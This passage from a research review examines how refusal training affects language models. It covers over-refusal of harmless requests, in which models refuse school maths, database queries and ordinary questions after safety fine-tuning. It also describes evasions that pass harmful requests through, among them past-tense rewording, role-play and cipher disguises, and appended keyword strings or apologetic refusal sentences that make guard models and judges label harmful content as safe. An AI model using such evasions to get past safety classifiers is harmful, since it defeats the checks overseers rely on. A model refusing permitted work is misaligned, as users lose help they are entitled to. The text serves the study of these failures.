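| Level 2 | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 | 14.86 | 91.97 | 62.25 |
| Level 3 | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 | 3.21 | 61.85 | 31.73 |

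Training made both models refuse harmless requests, even when the training data included helpful answers. The exact words mattered very little, since the level 1 rewordings lowered refusal by less than a point in both mixed runs. Refusal fell much further when the rewording dropped content. If these models learned triggers, the triggers were probably features that survive a paraphrase, such as the subject of a request or the events in it.

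### Specific triggers or a general habit?

After training only on refusals, Llama 3 refused 96% of even the most distant rewordings. It may have learned many triggers, but the result is equally consistent with a model that refuses everything. Other experiments make the second explanation quite plausible. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used SFT to train six models only on refusals, with harmful requests from one of five categories at a time. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the models refused 93–100% of harmful requests and 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones. The refusal rate for harmless requests was below 30% in only one combination.

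The mixed runs are more informative. A general habit of refusing should affect all four kinds of request about equally, but Llama 3 refused 71% of the remainders and 45% of the level 3 requests, while Llama 2 refused 67% and 32%. Some of Llama 2's difference existed before training. Training added 45 percentage points to its refusal rate on the remainders, 50 at level 1, 47 at level 2 and 29 at level 3. For Llama 3, the increases were 68, 67, 61 and 43 points. Closeness to the harmful training requests therefore seems to matter, which supports the surface-trigger explanation.

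But 43 points is still a large increase for requests that have lost much of their connection to the training data. A row of unrelated harmless requests would show how much of the increase comes from a general tendency to refuse. Xue and colleagues' other runs are a rough substitute. They trained the uncensored Llama 3 on the same refusals plus Alpaca, a general set of instructions with helpful answers. The model then refused 57% of the ordinary user requests in a set called Koala, 96% of school maths problems and 99% of requests in a database-query test. School maths has almost nothing in common with burglary or fraud, so it's hard to see how resemblance to harmful requests could explain the maths refusals.

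If those runs used a similar mix to the runs in the table, Llama 3 refused the harmless remainders only about 14 percentage points more often than ordinary requests. For Llama 2, the gap was about 34 points. Both a general habit of refusing and more specific triggers probably contributed, in proportions that differed between the models.

Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. Here the reward came from a rule that checked whether the response was harmful, and training also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the uncensored Llama 3 refused none of the maths problems, 2% of the database requests and 7% of the Koala requests. Yet it refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard subset, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. This rules out refusing everything, but the model could have been responding to triggers or to an overly broad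 idea of harm. Xue and colleagues didn't run the rewording test on this model, which could have helped to separate the two. (They did find that training on the remainders with helpful answers reduced over-refusal under all three methods.)

### Similarity inside the model

Xue and colleagues also looked for triggers in the hidden states of Llama 2 after prefilled SFT on refusals alone. For each Koala request, they compared the hidden state at the final token with the states for the harmless remainders, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They averaged the similarity over the layers from layer 15 onwards, then over the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar remainders. Koala requests that the model refused were closer to the remainders than Koala requests that it answered.

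In their interpretation, the remainders act as anchors, and the model refuses requests for being close to them. The result is only a correlation, though, because nobody tested whether moving a request closer to the anchors would make the model refuse it.

The causation could even run the other way. This model refused 95% of the remainders, and Zhao, Huang et al. found that hidden states just before the response begins tend to group by whether the model is about to refuse. So a Koala request might look similar to a remainder because the model is about to refuse both. The remainders also share their subjects with the harmful requests they came from, so a Koala request that seems close to a remainder could instead be close to a harmful request. A stronger test would measure similarity before the safety training and check whether it predicts which requests the model refuses afterwards.

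### Changing one word

Changing a single feature gives much clearer evidence. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In VLGuard, a safety dataset for such models, more than 80% of the harmless requests began with "what", while only harmful requests began with "share". The researchers reworded harmless test requests to begin with "Share".

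Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.36% of these requests with either opening. After SFT on a mixture that included VLGuard, it refused 4.48% with the original wording and 91.76% with "Share". The difference between r₀₁ and r₀₀ in the two-by-two test is therefore 0.87. A general habit of refusing can't explain this gap, because the same model answered nearly all of the requests in their original form. Replacing "Share" with a blank token made refusal less likely, which suggests that the word itself triggers refusal, rather than some other effect of the rewording.

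Kim and Kim deliberately created triggers, again with SFT. They started with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a target response that gave only reasons. They then added a refusal sentence to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a chosen keyword. After training, the model answered fewer harmless requests containing that keyword, while its behaviour on other requests barely changed.

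### What happens under preference optimization

Nobody appears to have published the remainder-and-rewording test for a model trained with DPO on refusal pairs. The closest evidence for preference data comes from Chen, Yao and colleagues, who tested a LLaVA model trained through reinforcement learning on preference pairs from SPA-VL, a dataset in which many questions begin with "what". When they reworded harmless questions to begin with "What", the refusal rate rose from about 39% to nearly 79%. So preference data can produce an opening-word trigger too, at least when training uses reinforcement learning. For DPO, they give only example responses, which show the same kind of failure but not how common it is.

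In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on models trained with preference optimization to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The method they tested, *SecAlign* (2024), uses preference pairs in which the chosen response follows the user's instruction and the rejected one follows the hidden instruction. Both responses are answers, so these aren't refusal pairs.

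Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Mistral on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Llama 3 refused 8 of them before preference optimization and 18 afterwards, while Mistral's refusals fell from 3 to none. Because these numbers are small and the two models changed in opposite directions, the test provides little evidence about whether preference optimization makes models refuse in response to particular words.

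They found that position had a larger effect. When they put two harmless exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in one prompt, the SecAlign version of Mistral refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. For Llama 3, the figures were 3.5% and 34.0%. Before SecAlign training, neither model refused more than 4% of the questions in either position. In *SecAlign*'s own example, the hidden instruction comes last and the chosen response ignores it. A model that refuses the second question is therefore doing something close to what the pairs taught it, but where it has no reason to ignore the question.

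Other work suggests that DPO can reduce over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After SFT on human-checked data, one model refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding DPO reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. DPO clearly made this model more selective, whereas in Zbib and colleagues' Arabic results, refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests moved together. The Hausa results don't show which features of the harmless requests still refused after DPO caused those refusals.

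The source of the refusals may also affect how broadly the model learns to refuse. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two kinds of chosen response for DPO. Refusals written by people inflated the model's refusal rate, but refusals that the model wrote itself, when a system prompt told it to refuse, did not. The report attributes this difference to the human-written text being very improbable for the model, so that DPO had to force a larger change.

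### Keyword bias in guard models

Triggers can also come from the tools researchers use to label safety data and score experiments. One such tool is a guard model, a classifier that marks requests or responses as harmful or harmless. Many guard models are language models trained for this task with SFT on labelled examples, so they can learn shortcuts too.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for keyword shortcuts in guards that classify requests. They began by measuring how strongly each word w in a guard's training data goes with a label y, harmful or safe, using local mutual information:

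LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is positive when the word makes the label more likely than usual. Multiplying by p(w, y), how often the word and label occur together, gives common words more weight. In the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard, the tokens most strongly tied to the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful requests tended to be commands beginning with words like "Write" or "Create". Much of this data was machine-generated, and the generator apparently tended to phrase harmless requests as questions.

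To test whether the guards had learned this, the researchers took 683 harmful requests from OR-Bench and added a meaningless string of up to 100 safe-associated words to the end of each. WildGuard wrongly passed about 20 of the altered requests, when its usual accuracy on this benchmark suggests it would have passed about 5 of the originals. Another guard, NemoGuard, passed 135, compared with an estimated 40 of the originals. In the opposite test, the researchers used random strings of harmful-associated words, and longer strings caused more false alarms even though they didn't ask for anything.

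Tasawong and colleagues then tried to correct for the bias in WildGuard after training. They shuffled the words of each request, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted part of the guard's score for the shuffled version from its score for the original. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harm raised precision (the share of flagged requests that were really harmful) from 69.2% to 75.0%, but cut recall (the share of harmful requests that the guard flagged) from 93.6% to 86.3%. Recall fell because the keywords had been contributing to correct decisions as well as mistakes.

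Filters that detect prompt injection also differ in whether they react to trigger words or flag prompts in general. Li and colleagues removed attack-associated words from harmless prompts and ran the prompts through several of these filters. ProtectAIv2's false-alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words had caused over half of its false alarms. The rate for a filter from the company deepset fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%, because that filter flagged nearly everything with or without those words.

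### Judges that mistake refusal phrases for safety

Guards that classify responses have a different regularity in their training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined 21,286 responses to harmful requests in WildGuard's training set. All 10,651 refusals carried the label "unharmful". In the training set of another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A guard could therefore learn that a phrase like "I cannot" means a response is safe, even though a response can apologise and then give the dangerous instructions.

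The researchers tested this by adding a sentence to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful responses. They used three refusal sentences and three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." For each kind of sentence, the table shows the share of all 282 harmful responses in one test set for which at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

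| Guard | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard had caught only 67% of the harmful responses to begin with, so a refusal sentence reversed its verdict on more than half of those it caught. Fuller refusals changed more verdicts. "I cannot" changed 4.63%, "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.35%, and the same sentence with an apology changed 37.72%. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed none.

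The last two guards in the table were trained on Aegis2, a dataset with 5,200 additional safe responses that include direct refusals, explanations of harm, and offers of other help. This more varied data may have protected them, but the guards differ in other ways too, so we can't conclude that from the comparison.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the guards were misclassifying these responses as genuine refusals, using the five guards that also predict whether a response is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed its refusal verdict 62% of the time. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was only 19%. The sentence therefore often led a guard to class a response as harmless even though the guard still classed it as compliance.

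The researchers also weakened the shortcut by switching off selected parts of the guards. Across seven guards, the average share of verdicts that changed on this test fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and the guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before.

Judges that compare two responses, as they must to label preference pairs, have a similar weakness. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which response was safer. They paired each response with a copy that opened with an apology and a refusal, so the right verdict was a tie. The apologetic copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 83 points when GPT-4o was. Command R Plus showed almost no preference, and the smaller Command R preferred the original.

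The bias was weaker but still substantial when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 13 with GPT-4o. These are old models, and newer judges may well do better. But the usual check on a judge, agreement with human labels, wouldn't reveal the problem, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to such phrases. Combining three judges with different biases reduced the preference for apologies but didn't remove it.

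### How a biased judge affects training and evaluation

Suppose a developer asks a model for two responses to a request for a forged medical certificate. Both provide the certificate, but one begins with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". A judge that favours apologies would mark that response as chosen, and DPO would then raise its probability relative to the other. Because the two responses are equally harmful, the pair teaches the model to use refusal phrasing but nothing about harm.

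A guard that classifies requests can bias the preference pairs at an earlier stage. If it associates commands with harm, it will label some harmless commands as harmful, and a developer who relies on those labels will choose refusals as the preferred responses to those commands. Training on these pairs would teach the model to refuse commands, even if the original requests contained no such bias. These effects follow from the measured biases, but neither Feng and colleagues nor Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant trained a model on the biased labels, so the size of the effects is unknown.

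In evaluation, the same bias can make a model look safer than it is. Take 1,000 responses to harmful requests, of which 300 are harmful, so the true attack success rate is 30%. At the accuracy Feng and colleagues measured, WildGuard would catch about 202 of the 300 and report a rate of about 20%. Now suppose the model learns to open every response with "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" and changes nothing else. WildGuard would catch only about 89, and the reported rate would fall to about 9%. (This ignores false alarms and any verdicts that change in the other direction.)

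Simple keyword counting has a cruder version of the same problem. Xue and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", whatever came after it. Their training taught the models to produce such phrases, so some of the responses they counted as refusals may have been apologies followed by help.

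## Whether refusals carry over to new topics and new phrasings

No training set can include every harmful request, so a model's safety depends largely on how it handles requests it hasn't seen. Some of these involve a new harm, as when a model trained to refuse help with burglary gets a question about poisoning. Others put a familiar harm in a new form, such as a request for help with a burglary inside a short story.

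The model's behavior in each case depends on the rule it learned from the refusals. The table gives the predicted behavior for five possible rules.

| Rule the model learned | New harm, familiar form | Known harm, new form | Harmless request, familiar form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harm in general | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Refuse only the harms in the training data | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
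| Refuse a form, such as blunt commands | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Refuse a subject, such as anything about locks | Answers | Refuses if the subject is still obvious | Refuses if it has that subject |
| Refuse everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Refusing harmful requests on new topics is, alone, weak evidence that a model responds to harm. If all the training requests were blunt commands, the model may have learned to refuse blunt commands, and it would then also refuse one about a harm it had never seen. Refusing harmful requests in new phrasings is weak evidence too, because the subject often stays the same and the model may be responding to that. Tests also need harmless requests with the same form or subject, which a model that recognises harm would answer and these models would refuse.

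Topics also overlap, so keeping a harm out of training takes some care. To train models on harassment requests with no chemical or biological content, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used two judge models to screen 700 requests, removed two that touched on chemistry or biology, and trained on 500 of the rest.

### DPO with topics and styles held out

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, held out both topics and styles when they trained models with DPO. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and labelled them by hand with 27 narrow topics, which they grouped into nine broad ones. They put each request into 18 attack styles from earlier work and two more, the past tense and the technical report, produced with a language model. The resulting dataset, Egida,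 has 61,830 requests, including the plain versions.

The training split covers six of the nine broad topics and 11 of the 20 styles. The test split covers the other three topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and the other nine styles, including the two that drew the most unsafe responses from the original models.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion. Each model first responded to the training requests, and the researchers kept the requests that drew an unsafe answer. That answer became the rejected response. The chosen response was a safe reply that one of two other models had written to the *plain* version of the request, so the pairs taught the model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 unsafe answers to train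 on.

After training, the attack success rate on unseen topics and styles fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen-7B, which improved steadily as the data grew. Model family mattered more than size. Llama-8B was safer than Qwen-72B after only 1,000 pairs, although the larger models had started out safer.

Success rates varied little between topics but considerably between styles, and the hardest styles differed from model to model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of topics in the training data from one to six and the number of styles from one to 12. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more.

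That result counts against the idea that DPO taught these models a separate trigger for each topic or style. If it had, training on a single topic should have had little effect on the others. But the result fits two other explanations equally well. DPO could have strengthened a general ability to recognise harm, or it could have made the models more cautious about everything.

The over-refusal results suggest that the answer depends on the model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues counted refusal phrases in responses to OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The rates stayed fairly stable in three of the four models, but with close to 4,000 training pairs, Llama-70B's rose above 20% on both the full benchmark and its hard subset. Llama-70B was also the safest of the four, which looks like general caution. The researchers then trained on much more data by adding requests from other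 public datasets. With 50,000 samples, Llama-8B refused up to 35% of the full benchmark and 70% of the hard subset, while Qwen-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000.

### How much the Egida results show

All four models had already been through their developers' safety training, including DPO. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares models at different stages of training and reports that base models almost never refuse, while the instruction-tuned versions refuse reliably but also refuse more harmless requests. So Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues probably extended refusals that the models already had, which may be much easier than creating them. This would explain why 2,000 pairs were enough and why variety mattered so little.

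DPO can fail completely when the model has had no safety SFT first. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO this way on a small Brazilian Portuguese model. In one attempt, the model learned to rank nearly all its training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. This is a very small test of a single one-billion-parameter model, but it shows that a good training margin does not guarantee refusals on new harmful requests.

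The new topics in Egida aren't very different from the old ones either. The training topics include terrorism and bioterrorism, while the test topics include guns and bioweapons. One of the held-out styles comes from the same attack method as two of the training styles. Because every test request combines a new topic with a new style, the overall result can't show how well the models would have handled either change alone.

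A more serious gap is the lack of tests on harmless requests in disguise. Every disguised request in Egida's training data was harmful, so a model could lower its loss by learning to refuse role-play, odd formatting or requests for technical reports. OR-Bench wouldn't detect this because its requests aren't disguised. To rule it out, researchers would have to write harmless requests in the same 20 styles and count the refusals.

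The researchers tried adding general preference data to the training mix. It made the models less safe at every proportion they tested, and they recommend leaving it out. However, they judged the mixtures by attack success and not by over-refusal, so they measured the loss of safety but not whether the harmless data reduced over-refusal, which is its main benefit. General preference pairs also don't necessarily have a refusal as the rejected response, so they may never have supplied the contrast that DPO needs.

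The guard model Llama Guard 3 labeled responses as safe or unsafe. Across 1,000 requests, its labels matched those of individual human reviewers 78% of the time, excluding cases the reviewers marked as uncertain. The reviewers agreed with each other about 75% of the time, so the guard did as well as a person, but more than a fifth of its labels were still open to dispute. It also helped select the chosen responses, so its mistakes could have affected both training and testing. Refusal phrases can make guard models more likely to label a response safe, so training that adds such phrases may make a model look somewhat safer than it is. This seems unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points, but it might account for part of a drop of 10.

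### Changing only one thing at a time

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) comes closer to testing new topics and new phrasings separately, again with DPO. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using Gemini's refusals as the chosen responses. In one run, they removed every request about Native Americans from the training data, and the model still became much better at refusing attacks on that group. In another, they removed one style of disguise, which presents the harmful request as the product of a logical argument. The share of these requests that the model resisted rose from 6% to 39%.

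Refusals therefore carried over better to a new group than to a new disguise, as we would expect if the model had learned the form trigger in the table. But a new group is a fairly small change in the type of harm, since hateful requests about different groups can share nearly all their wording. The model was also weakest against the held-out disguise to begin with, and a rise from 6% to 39% is still a lot of transfer for a model that small.

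*Safety in Batches?* (2026) adds the harmless control that Egida lacks. It studied an attack that hides a harmful question among harmless ones in a single prompt, and used DPO to teach Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the harmful one. Attack success fell to zero, even when the surrounding questions came from categories absent from training. When given batches of ordinary maths problems, the model could still solve most of those it had solved before, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse batches. A batch containing a harmless question about locks or poisons would have been a stricter test, because maths problems don't look at all harmful.

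### The past-tense gap

The best-known failure on new phrasing involves little more than a change of tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted an attack as successful if any attempt drew a harmful answer. The table shows success rates with GPT-4 as the judge, along with results for a similar experiment using the future tense.

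| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Most of these models had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the failure can't be attributed to either one. R2D2 is the clearest case involving DPO. It started as a model trained with SFT and DPO and was then trained further against automated attacks, but the further training did nothing to protect it against requests reworded in a different tense.

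Allowing 20 attempts per request inflates the success rate, but even a single past-tense attempt succeeded against GPT-4o 57% of the time. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success on every request, 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them. They failed on 12%, so the rewording must work very well on some requests and hardly at all on others.

Attacks succeeded consistently less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for hacking, fraud and economic harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the more resistant requests contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to prompt a correct refusal. If so, the models were relying on surface triggers even when they refused correctly.

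Other changes of form cause much less trouble. The same paper cites earlier findings that preference training in English carries over to other languages. It offers an untested hypothesis that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but represent past and present differently. This would explain why translating a request can matter less than changing its tense, even though translation changes far more words.

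Working instructions are just as useful to a criminal whether the question asks how to do something or how people did it in the past. Past-tense questions may still be less harmful in other cases, since historians ask them all the time. The measured rate of harmful answers also depended on which model judged them. For GPT-4o, it was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge but 65% with Llama-3 70B.

Adding a small share of past-tense refusals to the fine-tuning data can close the gap, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, attack success fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal on harmless requests about similar topics rose from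 3% to 6%. At 5% refusals, attack success fell to zero but over-refusal reached 22%. At 30%, the model refused 61% of the harmless requests.

So once the form was in the training data, refusals transferred readily to new requests in that form. But it's hard to say what the model learned. The tests included no harmless questions about the past, so a model that refused to explain how people used to make gunpowder or treat smallpox would have scored just as well.

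Later models were more resistant, but unevenly. OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's on 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 kinds of disguise. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but the past tense was the most effective disguise against them. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, often failed. Both companies have since replaced all of these models.

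OpenAI's published examples support both sides of the argument about historical questions. Claude Opus 4 answered one about the promotion of racism with an account of segregation laws and propaganda suitable for a school textbook, which OpenAI counted as a failure. But OpenAI's o4-mini answered a question about restaurants with detailed methods for deceiving health inspectors. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader made many errors, especially when a model redirected a request instead of refusing it bluntly, and concluded that these errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

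### Familiar and disguised requests after SFT

The models in these tests had complicated training histories, which makes their failures hard to trace to a cause. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained base versions of Llama 3.1 using only SFT. Their larger training set paired 5,000 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF with direct refusals, and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the responses.

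They tested the models on plain harmful requests and four kinds of disguise: role-play templates, a pretence that the conversation is in cipher, the past tense, and persuasive framing. The table gives attack success rates. The "Single" column uses one response, generated by taking the most probable token at each step. The other columns use best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N responses with some randomness and only the best one counts.

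| Requests | 8B: single | 70B: single | 8B: best of 8 | 70B: best of 8 | 8B: best of 64 | 70B: best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 70.0% | 20.5% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| Cipher | 58.0% | 94.5% | 34.0% | 71.0% | 16.5% | 35.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 29.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% |

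The single responses show a very large gap between plain and disguised requests, and more training data of the same kind didn't reliably close it. Moving from 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests to the larger set lowered the 8B model's failure rate on past-tense requests from 66% to 50%, but raised it from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play, from 50% to 58% for cipher and from 84% to 92% for persuasion. The larger set also had a smaller share of refusals, which may have contributed to these increases. In Egida, more data clearly helped, perhaps because the training requests were themselves disguised.

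Refusal training can work on disguised requests. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse with far more resources. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time with role-play, 0% with the cipher, 21% with the past tense and 32% with persuasion. It's slightly older than the models they trained themselves, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large.

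### What best-of-N sampling can reveal

Wang and colleagues also argue from the best-of-N columns that the models must already have the knowledge they need to refuse disguised requests, since attack success falls so much with more samples. In their view, refusal training merely fails to bring out this knowledge consistently. This would be good news, because developers would only have to draw on an existing ability.

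The inference depends on how they picked the best response. Their account gives the number of samples and the temperature, which controls the randomness, but no separate rule for selection. The judge was Llama Guard 3. The natural reading is that an attack failed if the guard judged at least one of the N responses safe, and that is a very easy test to pass. If a model has a chance p of responding safely each time, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one safe response in N is

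1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05 and N = 128, the probability of at least one refusal is 99.9%, so a model that answered a harmful request 95% of the time would almost certainly pass.

On that reading, the results also suggest that the ability varies widely between requests. With eight samples, persuasive requests succeeded against the 8B model 64% of the time. If the model had been equally likely to respond safely to each of these requests, the chance of a safe response would have been about 5.4% per sample, and only 3% of the attacks would have succeeded with 64 samples. In fact, 32% did, so for about a third of the persuasive requests the model didn't produce a single safe response in 64 samples.

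An occasional safe response doesn't have to come from knowledge of the harm, either. A model that refused 5% of all requests at random, harmful or not, would improve with more samples in the same way. A model that sometimes gave irrelevant replies would too, since a guard should judge those replies to be safe. A study could check for this by putting harmless requests in the same disguises and comparing the refusal rates per sample. A model that refuses 20% of harmful requests in cipher and 2% of harmless ones has detected something about the harm, while a model that refuses 5% of each has not.

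Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the opposite rule, counting an attack as successful if even one of 20 attempts produced a harmful answer. Under that rule, a model with an even chance of refusing on each attempt would look almost completely unsafe, though it would look almost perfectly safe if one refusal in 20 were enough. Readers can infer little about what the model has learned from either score without the rate for a single sample.

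Wang and colleagues support their argument with pictures of the model's hidden states, which they reduced to two dimensions. Plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from ordinary helpful requests, but disguised harmful requests overlapped with the helpful ones. They interpret this using a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that learn from one kind of data and face another:

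ε_test ≤ ε_train + d + λ

Here ε_train is the error rate on the familiar kind of request and ε_test is the error rate on the new kind. The term d measures how far apart the two kinds are in the model's representation, and λ is the error that no amount of training would remove. SFT on refusals makes ε_train small, but if it leaves d large, the model may still do badly on disguised requests.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large d allows failure without causing it, and the researchers judged d from the pictures without calculating it. The pictures fit the idea that the model learned a shortcut. But they compare disguised harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones, which differ in form as well as in harm, and a two-dimensional picture leaves out most of the information in a hidden state. The model might separate harmful from harmless requests within a disguise along some direction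 that the picture doesn't show. (Wang and colleagues also trained models to reason through safety guidelines before responding, and attack success fell considerably.)

### Four preference methods on unfamiliar data

The choice of training method could matter as much as the data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO and ORPO with PPO and KTO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model against a separate reward model. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.

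They began with a LLaMA-7B model that had SFT on general instructions but no safety data. They then trained it with each method on general preferences and 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and two datasets that weren't in the training mix. In "Best of 16", the reward model chooses among 16 responses from the original SFT model.

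| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

Refusals carried over to the unfamiliar datasets to some extent with all four methods, and very well with DPO and PPO. Unlike the Brazilian Portuguese model, this one learned to refuse through DPO without earlier safety training, so such training helps but isn't essential.

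Janiak and colleagues measure generalisation by the gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar data, which can mislead. The SFT model had trained on none of the three safety datasets, yet its rate of harmful answers ranges from 19.5% to 91.3% across them, so the datasets must differ in difficulty. It's safer to compare methods on the same dataset. The unfamiliar datasets also don't isolate a new type of harm or a new form of request. BeaverTails comes from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF, and both cover a wide range of harms.

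ORPO came last of the four methods on both unfamiliar datasets. Janiak and colleagues suggest that its imitation term may be responsible, since SFT alone also generalised poorly. But each method used its own learning rate and other settings, so the loss isn't the only difference between them.

The ranking also changed with the model, so DPO's strong result on LLaMA-7B does not hold for every model. In a repeat of the experiment on Qwen2, without PPO, KTO did best, with harmful answers to 16.9% of the BeaverTails requests and 15.8% of the DataAdvisor requests. DPO's rates were 42.4% and 42.1%, and ORPO was again last with 47.6% and 59.8%.

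The best-of-16 row is a useful comparison with Wang and colleagues' experiment. For that row, a reward model chose the response without access to the final verdict, as in real use, and the improvement on unfamiliar data was modest. The SFT model had never learned to refuse, so it may have produced few safe responses to choose from. The reward model may also have failed to pick a safe response when there was one.

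False refusals of ordinary instructions were rare, at 2.2% or less for DPO on LLaMA-7B. But ordinary instructions have little in common with harmful requests, so even a model that had learned to refuse every question about locks or poisons would rarely have refused them.

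## Training on matched harmful and harmless requests

Ordinary instructions are about as uninformative in training as in testing, because a model can learn to answer them all and still refuse anything about locks. To rule this out, the data must include a harmless request about a lock, with an answer marked as better than a refusal.

### The comparison that refusal pairs leave out

For the filing cabinet theft, a matched harmless request might come from someone who wants to open the same kind of cabinet to retrieve their own documents. In its preference pair, the chosen response gives useful advice, such as ordering a new key from the manufacturer. The rejected response is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which is the right response in the pair about the theft.

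Suppose a model responds only to what the two requests share, so that its margin in favour of refusing, m, is the same for both. The average DPO loss over the two pairs is then

½ [ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ]

This is smallest when m is 0, where it equals log 2, the loss before training. Leaning towards refusal lowers the loss on the theft but raises it by more on the harmless request. To get below log 2, the model has to use something that differs between the two. (It could also judge the responses alone, ranking helpful answers above refusals and refusals above burglary instructions, whatever the request.)

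A maths problem doesn't create this pressure. In the two-feature toy model, it has neither harm nor a trigger, so both features are zero and training on it would leave both weights unchanged.

Most experiments with matched data have used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has no rejected responses. A helpful answer to a matched harmless request has an effect similar to that of a rejected response, because it competes with the refusals the model is learning for similar requests.

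### Training on harmless remainders

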